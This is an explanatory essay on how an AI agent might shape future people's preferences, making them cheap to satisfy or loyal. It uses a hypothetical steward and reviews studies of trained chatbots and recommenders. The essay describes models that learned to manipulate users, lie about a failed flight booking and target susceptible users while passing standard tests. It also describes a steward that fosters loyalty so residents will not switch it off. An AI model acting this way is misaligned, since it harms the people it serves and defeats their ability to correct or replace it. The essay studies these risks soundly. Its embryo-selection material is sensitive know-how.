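# AI Agents That Give Future People Convenient Preferences and Traits

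## What shaping a convenient population would involve

A convenient population is a set of future people whose preferences or traits an agent chose because they suit that agent. The agent could be a government, an employer or a generation of parents. In AI safety, it is a powerful AI system with enough influence over medicine, schools or matchmaking to affect which people are born and what they grow up wanting. Nobody has reported an AI system attempting this, so that agent is hypothetical. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people alive now already affect whether future people exist, how many there are, who they are and what they desire, while people in the remote future can do nothing comparable in return.

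### The steward case

An AI, the steward, manages a settlement of 1,000 people on a budget of 10,000 units of resources a year. Each unit is a bundle of food, living space, energy, medical care and so on. The steward divides the budget equally, so everyone gets 10 units. An ordinary person needs 20 units to have all their wants met, so 10 units cover half of them. Someone whose preferences take fewer resources to satisfy might need only 10, so the same ration covers all their wants.

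Suppose the steward's objective is the share of wants it satisfies, averaged over the residents. Today's score is 50%, and there are two ways to get it to 100%. The steward can double the supply to 20,000 units. Or it can leave the supply alone and influence the next generation, so that the thousand people who succeed the present residents need 10 units each. Half measures pay too. If a fraction *c* of the next generation has cheap preferences and everyone still gets 10 units, the average share of wants met is

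*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × ½ = ½ + *c*/2

so an evenly mixed generation scores 75%.

Each resident gets 10 units both before and after the change. Changing the people doesn't produce any more meals; it only lowers the total of wants against which the steward measures the meals. The case stipulates that the new people are healthy, that their lives are well worth living and that their contentment is genuine. If they were secretly miserable, the change would be easy to condemn, but for uninteresting reasons. No one dies early or loses a ration. The present residents live out their lives, and the change begins with their successors.

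### Cheap preferences and loyal traits

People whose preferences take few resources to satisfy are convenient for the steward. So are people with loyal traits, which are dispositions that favour it, such as trust in it, obedience or a dislike of alternatives. A population could have both, but neither requires the other.

Suppose one resident likes small rooms and plain food, is completely satisfied with 10 units, and believes that no machine should govern a settlement. Every year she runs for the council on a promise to switch the steward off. Her neighbour wants 20 units and gets 10. He has been disappointed for most of his life, but he trusts the steward, blames the weather for the shortages and votes as it recommends. A steward that counts satisfied wants would score her twice as high as him, but one that aims to stay in charge would do much better with residents like him.

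The difference between making people easy to satisfy and making them loyal matters most when the steward makes mistakes. People who are easy to satisfy can still notice that it is failing and replace it, but loyal people may not, even if their needs take many resources to meet.

Some people already advocate something like making people who need fewer resources, for reasons unconnected with AI. In *Human Engineering and Climate Change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) discussed modifying human bodies to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Their ideas included making people smaller and using a skin patch to prime the immune system against proteins in beef, so that eating it becomes unpleasant. They estimated that reducing average height in the US by 15 cm would reduce body mass by 23% in men and 25% in women, and metabolic rate by 15% and 18%. They thought it was already possible to select embryos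 for shorter children. They added that if each family had a fixed emissions allowance, having smaller children would let some families have more of them. This is the same calculation as the steward's, with carbon in place of units.

Liao and his co-authors had voluntary measures in mind and argued only that the idea deserves consideration. Their shorter child has smaller needs and eats less for the same satisfaction, while their patch-wearer has different preferences and stops wanting a resource-intensive food. The steward would count both as needing fewer units per satisfied person. Neither change would make people fonder of whoever ran the programme.

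Liao and colleagues' proposal to enhance altruism with drugs comes closer to loyalty. They cite experiments in which people who received the hormone oxytocin shared more money with strangers and behaved in a more trustworthy way. They wanted to increase cooperation on environmental problems, but conceded that the same change might leave a community more vulnerable to exploitation. So a disposition that parents or doctors choose for everybody's good could work as a loyal trait if an agent knows how to exploit it.

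### Four means

In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined an age that gains the power to make its descendants what it pleases, "by eugenics and scientific education". The essayist Joe Carlsmith, who connects Lewis's worry to AI, objects that Lewis conflated changing which people will exist with changing a particular person's values. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares about paperclips, and you divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Whatever else you have done, you haven't rewired Alice's brain, because she never existed.

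The steward has four means of shaping the next generation, and they fall on different sides of that line.

| Means | When it acts | On whom | Does it change who exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | After fertilisation in the laboratory, before implantation | A batch of embryos | Yes: a different embryo becomes the child |
| Gene editing | At the embryo stage | A single embryo | Usually not |
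| Partner choice | Before conception | Prospective parents | Yes: different couples have different children |
| Culture | From birth onwards | People who already exist | Not directly, though it affects who has children later, with whom and when |

The entry for gene editing is based on the view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit adopted, that who a person is depends at least partly on which egg met which sperm. Embryo selection replaces one embryo with another that came from a different egg and sperm, while editing alters some of the DNA in the same embryo. A child from an edited embryo would therefore have existed without the edit but been different, whereas a child from a selected embryo would not have existed without the selection. The table says "usually" because an extensive enough edit might make it doubtful that this is still the same child. Also, a couple who would otherwise have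 conceived at home will have a different child anyway if they go to a clinic for editing.

Culture covers schooling, media, prices and the layout of daily life. The steward cannot avoid influencing it, since every school, for example, needs some timetable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how interaction with AI systems forms people's preferences, argues more generally that any design opens up some actions and restricts others, and that over time this shapes what people come to want.

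Culture also affects partner choice. The European Commission found that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the European Union's Erasmus programme, which sends students to universities abroad, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most of them would very likely not exist if neither parent had taken part. No official picked those children or had any view about what they should be like, but a steward running a student exchange could have such a view.

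The four means differ in how available they are today. Partner choice and culture are as old as human society. Embryo selection is already sold commercially, and D'Agostino's *Optimized Offspring* dates to 2019 the first commercial service that ranks embryos by polygenic score, a sum of many small genetic effects used to predict a trait. Several companies now offer such screening for traits that include IQ and appearance, according to the University of Oxford's *Early Career Researchers Propose Ethical Best Practices*. But the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that the method is unproven and that clinics should not use it for now. Gene editing is further off. D'Agostino recounts that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after creating the first gene-edited babies, a case that became public in 2018. She also reports that researchers at Columbia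 University have since edited early embryos far more accurately, but that their leader, Dieter Egli, does not consider the technique ready for reproduction. The work on embryo selection and gene editing concerns diseases and traits, and it is harder to say how far any of the four means could change what a person wants.

### The rules the steward obeys

So far nothing holds the steward back except the limits of its tools. Suppose, then, that its designers were careful people who gave it three rules, and that it follows them without exception:

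- Do not harm: make no particular person worse off than that same person would otherwise have been.
- Do not manipulate: do not change what people believe or want by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or otherwise getting around their judgement.
- Respect autonomy: let people run their own lives, and do not override the choices they make about them.

The steward treats these rules as what the political philosopher Robert Nozick called side constraints. A side constraint limits what an agent may do to a person, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example that A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. An agent with the goal of minimising killings would kill B. Similarly, the steward will not manipulate one resident to prevent the manipulation of three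 others.

In optimisation terms, the steward discards every available act that breaks a rule and picks the highest-scoring act that remains. The rules do not change the scores, so if a way of shaping the next generation breaks no rule, the steward has as much reason to choose it as it would have had with no rules at all.

*Absolutist AI* (2023) argues for building constraints of this sort into advanced systems, because people may not know what goals such a system has, and it would help if it refused to use certain means whatever its goals were. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that adding absolute prohibitions is so simple, because real acts carry risks. A rule against any act with a nonzero chance of serious harm would leave the AI unable to do anything. A rule that allowed risk up to some threshold would still need a further principle for cases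 where every option exceeds the threshold and one is far worse than the rest. The steward case avoids this difficulty by assuming that the steward knows what its acts will bring about, but we still have to ask whether the rules would forbid the plan.

The rule against harm is a narrow harm prohibition because it compares a person only with that same person under a baseline (the course of events used to measure harm), not with other possible people. This matches what philosophers call the strong person-affecting view of harm, and it is close to how people ordinarily think. If a factory poisons a river, the villagers downstream are worse off than they would have been if the river had stayed clean.

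The comparison is difficult to apply to identity-affecting acts, which change which people come to exist, not only how they fare. Embryo selection and partner choice are obvious examples, but almost anything that shifts the moment of a conception is one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* notes that even a split second's delay would very probably result in a different sperm reaching the egg.

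Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. People try to talk her out of it, partly by telling her that having a child now will be worse for the child, since she could give it a better start in life if she waited a few years. She has the child anyway, and he does get a poor start. But if she had waited, he would never have been born, and a different child would have had the better start. As long as his life is worth living, her decision was not worse for him, yet it still seems that she should have waited.

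This is the non-identity problem: an act seems not to make people worse off if they owe their existence to it, even when the act looks wrong. One option is to accept that the girl did nothing wrong, odd as that sounds. The philosopher David Boonin defends that answer for cases like hers, where the resulting life is worth living. Parfit instead held that there can be an objection to a choice even if it is worse for nobody. Many philosophers have followed him in judging such choices by how well off people will be, whoever they turn out to be. A well-known problem is that the simplest form of this approach, which adds up everyone's well-being, can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes.

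The steward's designers chose the narrow rule. A child whom the steward selects because his preferences will be easy to satisfy is in much the same position as the girl's son, except that he will grow up with everything he wants.

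## Why an agent would want people who are easy to satisfy

The steward gains from that child because of an influence incentive, a feature of an agent's objective that rewards the agent for changing people's preferences. The steward's designers didn't ask for this incentive when they asked for contented residents.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well, and to refuse if she later asks for junk food. But its training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries than by encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food and ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

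### A person who changes while the AI acts

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error to collect reward. Engineers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the chance of each next state after each action, and one fixed reward function that scores every step.

Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible cognitive states for the person. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each state has its own reward function. An action by the AI can change both the world and the person's cognitive state. The same person can therefore score the same event differently in different states, and someone has to decide which score counts.

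The main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Ordinary Bob scores each step of exposure at −100 and each step of being left alone at +10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops, he becomes ordinary Bob again. No policy is best according to both sets of scores.

Suppose that whichever Bob exists at a given step scores that step. Ordinary Bob scores the first exposure and converted Bob scores all the rest, so constant exposure over *H* steps earns

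−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200

while leaving him alone earns 10*H*. Exposure wins once 90*H* is greater than 200, which first happens at three steps.

| Steps | Always expose Bob | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version in their Theorem 1. It concerns a person with two possible reward functions, in a finite world without chance events, where one action permanently switches the person from the first function to the second. Suppose the average score per step that the AI could earn over an indefinitely long run after the switch is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best average it could earn by never switching. Then over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy makes the switch. The loss from switching happens once and the gain recurs, so the total gain eventually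 exceeds the loss, however large the loss is. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he reverts when left alone. A child whom the steward selected as an embryo fits it better, since nobody can undo the selection.

A steward that planned one year ahead would have no reason to shape a generation, because the downsides come now and the satisfied adults come decades later. But a short planning horizon can create bad incentives too. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait earns a high score today but loses the user's trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to show it.

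One might object that Bob's numbers are rigged. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should be far more negative, and more so the more steps he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then inflate his scores too, and the two would keep exaggerating to outdo each other forever. They also point out that adding the scores assumes a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

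A harder problem is that influence is sometimes good. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates being nudged, while energised Diana is glad of it and would want it even when she is tired. The numbers in her case are exactly the same as in Bob's. Many people would side with energised Diana and with ordinary Bob, but an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

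### Whose preferences keep the score

Real-time scoring means scoring each step by the preferences a person has at that moment. A company does roughly this when it trains a recommender system (a program that picks items for a feed) to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that point, even if they have changed. Bob's case shows the problem with real-time scoring.

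The designers could instead let the final version of the person judge everything, on the theory that people are wiser in hindsight. That gives the agent even more reason to influence people. Ordinary Bob's objection no longer counts toward the total, and converting him is worthwhile after a single step, because the converted Bob gives it +100. Carroll and colleagues liken this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people compare a language model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

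Scoring the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out ordinary, in which case the AI leaves him alone. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and it will convert him back if he stops believing the theories. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

An AI that serves a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. He comes to hate the life and scores every further step at −10, even though all is going well by his original standards.

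Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in all, including some designed to prevent influence, and found none that was free of serious drawbacks.

### From one person to the next generation

Carroll and colleagues give examples that each follow a single person. They suggest that the model could also describe the changing preferences of a whole society, but they do not consider a society whose members are replaced. Applying the model to successive generations therefore extends it, and their theorem does not by itself establish anything about the extended model.

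In the extended model, the cognitive state describes how many people have ordinary preferences and how many have easy-to-satisfy ones. The steward's actions can change these numbers.

In the steward case so far, shaping the next generation was free. Suppose it costs 2 units a head, and the steward takes them from the first generation's rations. Those people now get 8 of the 20 units they need, so their satisfaction is 40%. Their successors need 10 units and get 10, so theirs is 100%. If the steward does nothing, both generations stand at 50%. Shaping gives an average of 70% against 50%. (The rule against harm would stop the steward from cutting anyone's ration in this way, so this is the calculation of an agent without rules.)

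By the earlier formula for a mixed generation, the shaping only has to work on more than one fifth of the second generation for the steward to do better than by doing nothing. If it works on everyone, the steward does better as long as the shaping uses fewer than 10 units per person, which is the first generation's entire ration.

The choice of scorer matters as much as it did for Bob:

| Whose preferences score the outcome | Shape the second generation | Do nothing |
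|---|---|---|
| Each generation scores its own time | 40 + 100 = 140 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| The last generation scores both | 80 + 100 = 180 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| The first generation scores both | 40 + 50 = 90 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Only people alive at the start count | 40 | 50 |

The 80 in the second row comes from people who need only 10 units judging that their ancestors, who got 8, did quite well. These people benefited from their ancestors' sacrifice, and it looks smaller to them because they judge it by their own needs.

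In the third row, the steward no longer gains by shaping people's preferences, but only because it is using somebody else's preferences to score outcomes. A child who has not been conceived has no cognitive state and therefore no initial preferences, so the steward must use the first generation's instead. If her grandparents loved large gardens and she would rather have a workshop, the steward will go on providing gardens. This is lock-in again, but of preferences she never held.

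The objective in the last row also removes the incentive, but it gives no weight to later people. Suppose the steward could borrow from the future, so that the first generation gets 15 units a head and the second gets 5. The first generation's satisfaction would rise to 75% and the second's would fall to 25%, and an objective that counts only the first generation would favour the loan. The list of people who count also has to stay fixed from the start. If the steward updates it to include whoever is alive at the time, the objective becomes real-time scoring again and the incentive returns.

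All this assumes that the steward may compare generations by the percentage of their wants that are satisfied. Under that measure, satisfying every want on a short list is twice as good as satisfying half the wants on a longer one. Somebody who thinks the longer list makes for a richer life will reject that comparison. But a designer who wants one number for how well people are doing could easily pick this percentage, because it seems to respect what people want.

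### What trained systems have learned to do

Experiments so far have studied only people who already exist, most of them simulated. These experiments test whether optimisation finds an incentive to influence people when there is one.

The closest match to the model is a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and content in that direction engaged the user more. The users started with similar tastes, but those whose tastes moved into either of two other regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users' tastes also drifted towards those they expected their feed to satisfy.

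One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the long run. Both pushed users' tastes towards a single spot, but the long-run system did so more strongly. Its total engagement score was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-run system. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the users' original tastes, the long-run system got −0.08 and the short-run system got 1.99. By the tastes that users would have developed with a random feed, the scores were −1.09 and 2.01.

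This is the steward's strategy on a small scale, but the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they took the users' psychology from an economic model. The simulation could not show how often real feeds offer the same opportunity.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots instead of feeds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug abuse or violence when users wanted encouragement, and lied that it had booked a flight when the booking tool had failed. Versions of another model, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion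 parameters, also became much more harmful.

Most of this behavior exploited preferences and weaknesses that the simulated users already had. The advice conversations came closer to changing what users wanted. In those conversations, users were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which made them rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

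Their most worrying result was that the model learned to target susceptible users. When only 2% of users in the therapy conversations were willing to reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else, so standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change. Using another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the trained model to replace lies with subtler attempts to talk people out of booking. Most of the training conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so they have not shown the long-run influence that the steward would need.

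El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content such as misrepresentation or disinformation became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, usually from a low base. For example, one model's win rate on social media rose by 7.5 percentage points, while the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Both exceptions came from the other model, whose social media disinformation fell. When real people compared sales pitches, they preferred a trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices. That is a modest edge, and the test covered only which pitch people liked, not what they want in life more broadly.

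There is also some evidence from a chatbot in production. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. People tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so training on the clicks would reward flattery. The chatbot's engineers used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers.

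*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model, which predicts human approval and can be used in training, did not reliably discourage them. So the incentive exists outside simulations, at least for short-term approval. The study mostly measured the potential for these effects, because transcripts rarely show what happened to the user.

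Researchers sometimes deliberately influence people to suit a training algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assigned participants to different ways of expressing their preferences, such as answering a reworded question. The aim was to make their answers fit the theory of preference on which the algorithm is based. This is a harmless way to get cleaner data, and it concerns how people report their preferences more than what they want.

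### Why an agent would want loyalty

An agent has an incentive to create preferences that are easy to satisfy only if its objective rewards satisfaction. But loyal traits are useful to an agent with almost any objective, because people who trust the agent are less likely to correct or replace it. If the steward's job were to maximise steel production, it would gain nothing directly from contented residents, but it would produce less steel if they voted to switch it off or give it a different job.

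The two motives can also reinforce each other. In the two-generation calculation, suppose the first generation has a 40% chance of removing the steward before the plan takes effect, in which case the second generation stays at 50%. The expected total for shaping falls from 140 to 120. If the steward made the present residents trusting enough to rule out removal, it would regain those 20 points, and it could use up to another 4 units per person on this before the gain disappeared.

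People can become attached to an AI without being satisfied by it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Adjusting the model's internal activity made it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning warm, personal and geared towards bonding. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 percentage points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, which also left people keener to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use did not discernibly benefit participants' psychological or social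 health.

These people are more like the steward's disappointed but loyal supporter than the woman who is happy with plain food. But the effects were small. Relationship-seeking versions raised reliance on the AI by less than 3 points on a 100-point scale, and feeling sad when a conversation ends is a much weaker reaction than refusing to let anyone replace the system.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to get the old model back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that many described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and that the backlash led OpenAI to restore it temporarily for paying users. One researcher cited in the paper warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern.

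Attachment was only one reason users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Of the 1,482 posts examined in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), 402, or 27%, expressed a relationship with the model. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o and found its successor less creative or less reliable. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) also concludes that the campaign had several kinds of reasons behind it, including doubts about whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had made the decision reasonably. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to secure its own survival. An agent that was trying to survive would benefit from both attached users and users who thought the replacement was worse, but only the second group would have reason to stop supporting it if a better replacement came along.

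## Choosing embryos and editing genes

An agent can try to win over existing people, or it can influence who is born. Embryo selection, which clinics already offer, is one way to influence who is born, and a short formula gives its average effect on a trait.

### From a batch of embryos to one child

During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical cycle yields three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. After a few days, the laboratory takes some cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Doctors then choose one embryo and transfer it to the womb.

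Clinics have long tested embryos' DNA for extra or missing chromosomes, or for a single mutation that causes a serious disease. Traits such as height and personality are harder to predict, because thousands of variants (points at which people's DNA commonly differs) each contribute a tiny amount. Researchers estimate these contributions with a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their measured traits and gives each variant a weight.

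To compute an embryo's polygenic score, a program counts the embryo's copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiplies each count by that variant's weight and adds up the results. Suppose three variants have weights of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.03. An embryo with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 0.05. Its sibling, with none, one and two copies, scores −0.05 and ranks lower. The American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

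Embryologists were ranking embryos by their appearance under the microscope long before these scores existed, and AI now does some of this work. In a trial that Illingworth and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, a deep-learning program chose the embryo for half of 1,066 patients and embryologists chose for the other half. The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with the program and 48.2% with the embryologists. The program took about a tenth of the time, but the trial failed to establish that it was as good. The program ranked embryos from images, and its target was a pregnancy. To select for a child's traits, a steward that ran such a clinic would have to give the program DNA data and a different target.

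### How much the best embryo gains

Let *n* be the number of embryos and *r*² the share of the variation in a trait that the score accounts for among unrelated people. The top-scoring embryo's expected advantage over an average embryo from the same couple is

gain = E[max of *n*] × √(*r*²/2)

The gain is given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ. One standard deviation is 15 points for IQ and about 6 cm for height among people of the same sex.

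E[max of *n*] is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the middle, on average. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Since it reaches only 3.24 for a thousand draws, a thousand embryos would give about twice the gain of ten. (Karavani and colleagues use a rougher approximation, which puts it at 1.7 times.)

The other term, √(*r*²/2), measures how much the scores of sibling embryos differ. The variance is divided by two because only half of it arises from the random selection of each parent's DNA that an embryo gets. The other half lies between families, because some couples have higher-scoring DNA than others, and choosing among one couple's embryos can't use it. The square root converts the variance into a standard deviation.

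| Share of variation explained (*r*²) | Gain with 5 embryos | Gain with 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.043 (the 2019 IQ score) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.243 (the 2019 height score) | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The formula assumes that the best embryo leads to a birth. If its transfer fails and the doctors move on to the second best of five, the first term drops from 1.16 to 0.50.

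Height, which Liao and his co-authors considered reducing by 15 cm to cut emissions, has one of the more accurate scores. Karavani and colleagues simulated the embryos of real and randomly matched couples and found that selecting for height would add about 3 cm with ten embryos and 2.5 cm with five. With ten embryos, the gain would rise to 4.24 cm if the score came to explain half the variation in height, and to at most about 5.5 cm if it explained everything that is heritable. Selecting for shorter children works the same way, so one generation of selection could reduce height by roughly a third of the 15 cm at best.

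These are averages, and any one child can turn out quite differently. Karavani's team also examined 28 large families whose children had grown up. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, a plain-language account of the research, reports that the child with the top height score was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. That is discouraging for a couple who want one tall child, but it would matter much less to a steward choosing for a thousand families, because good and bad luck would largely cancel out.

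### Scores for contentment and compliance

Nobody has published a polygenic score for needing fewer resources or for trusting an AI, so the steward would have to use a score for a related trait.

Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Neuroticism covers anxiety, depression and volatile moods, so low neuroticism is close to contentment. Agreeableness is the closest to loyalty, since it includes trust and respectfulness as well as compassion (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025, *Personality Genomics*).

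The largest genetic study of the Big Five, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), combined data from 611,037 to 1.14 million people per trait. Common variants explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variation in each trait. A score built from those variants can't explain more than this, so these percentages are upper limits on *r*². At these limits, the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos is 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations. More reliable questionnaires would raise the upper limit to 13.3% and the maximum gain to 0.40.

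Existing scores are below these ceilings. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues' 2019 score for risk tolerance explained less than 2% of the variation, and Okbay and colleagues' 2016 score for subjective wellbeing explained about 1%. With a score that explains 1%, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 0.11 standard deviations.

Scores for some traits also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. For example, a score for IQ may partly reflect a family's circumstances, which are the same for all of a couple's embryos. This explains much of the disagreement about how far selection could raise IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an early online analysis, put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten embryos, assuming that common variants explain at least a third of the variation in IQ. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions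 are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used a sibling-based estimate of 14% and arrived at 6 points.

Personality scores don't seem to have this problem. Schwaba and colleagues report that the scores predict personality differences between siblings as well as they do between strangers. That makes personality a better target than its low *r*² suggests, although the gain is still small.

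Among genetic scores for traits related to compliance, the strongest is for "externalising" behaviour, meaning trouble with self-control, such as drug use or breaking the law. Researchers built it by pooling data on seven traits, including risk tolerance, from 1.5 million people. *Do polygenic indices capture direct effects on child externalizing behavior problems* (Tanksley et al., 2024) reports that the score explained 9% to 10% of the variation in a combined measure of such behaviour. A combined measure removes much of the random error, so the score would explain less of the variation in any single behaviour. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours*, which drew on 10,000 pairs of twins, found that the score mostly reflects direct genetic influence on conduct problems and that it predicted callousness less well.

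Even a perfect score for self-control would be a poor guide to loyalty, because the resident who runs for the council every year to switch the steward off may well be patient, organised and law-abiding. Similarly, a cheerful temperament doesn't help a steward that counts satisfied wants, because a cheerful person can still want 20 units and get 10. It would help a steward that asks people how happy they are.

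Suppose, generously, that a score existed that predicted how many units a person needs, and that needs average 20 units with a standard deviation of 4. If the score had an *r*² of 0.10, choosing the best of ten embryos would reduce average needs to about 18.6 units, and a ration of 10 units would cover 54% of average needs instead of 50%. With an *r*² of 0.02, the ration would cover 52%. Reducing average needs to 10 units would require a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, about seven times what selection would achieve with the better score.

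Selection has more effect on the extremes than on the average. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, calculated that raising everyone's IQ by 2.5 points would cut the share of people below 70 by about a third, because most of them are only just below 70. In a settlement of 1,000, about 23 people would normally be more than two standard deviations less agreeable than average. If every couple chose the most agreeable of ten embryos, there would be about 9 such people with an *r*² of 0.10, and about 15 with an *r*² of 0.02. If it takes 20 such people to organise the steward's removal, there would probably be too few in either case.

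The Infinitesimal objects to this way of counting. A patient whose body mass index falls from 41 to 40 may cross the line for severe obesity but is hardly any healthier. Similarly, someone just inside the two-deviation line is almost as stubborn as someone just outside it. The objection is fair if opposition fades gradually as people become more agreeable, but it is weaker for all-or-nothing acts such as signing a petition.

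The steward would also need far more data than its settlement could provide. The first genome-wide study of the Big Five had 4,000 participants and found no reliable variants, and Schwaba and colleagues put the tipping point for finding them at about half a million. A steward with 1,000 residents would have to use scores developed elsewhere, but scores don't always transfer. The variants associated with agreeableness differ more between countries, age groups and questionnaires than those for the other four traits. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) gives the extreme example of a score for educational achievement based on women in the sixteenth century, which would predict nothing about women today. A score for trusting one's neighbours could likewise fail to predict trust in a machine that controls the food supply.

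### What companies sell and what parents choose

Companies advertise more than this evidence supports. In 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics launched a $5,999 service that promised to optimise embryos for intelligence, longevity, body mass index, eye colour and left-handedness, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Customers can compare up to 20 embryos. The comparison covers mental health as well as cognitive ability, according to Femtech Insider, so parents can already rank embryos on something close to contentment.

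The gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch overstates what a couple gains by choosing the best, because it is twice the gap between the best and the average. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* describes a newer score that explains 16.4% of the variation in a test of reasoning among unrelated people. If it worked equally well between siblings, the best of ten embryos would be 6.6 IQ points above the average and 13.2 above the worst. Without embryo testing, a couple would get an embryo that is average for the trait, so choosing the best would gain them 6.6 points.

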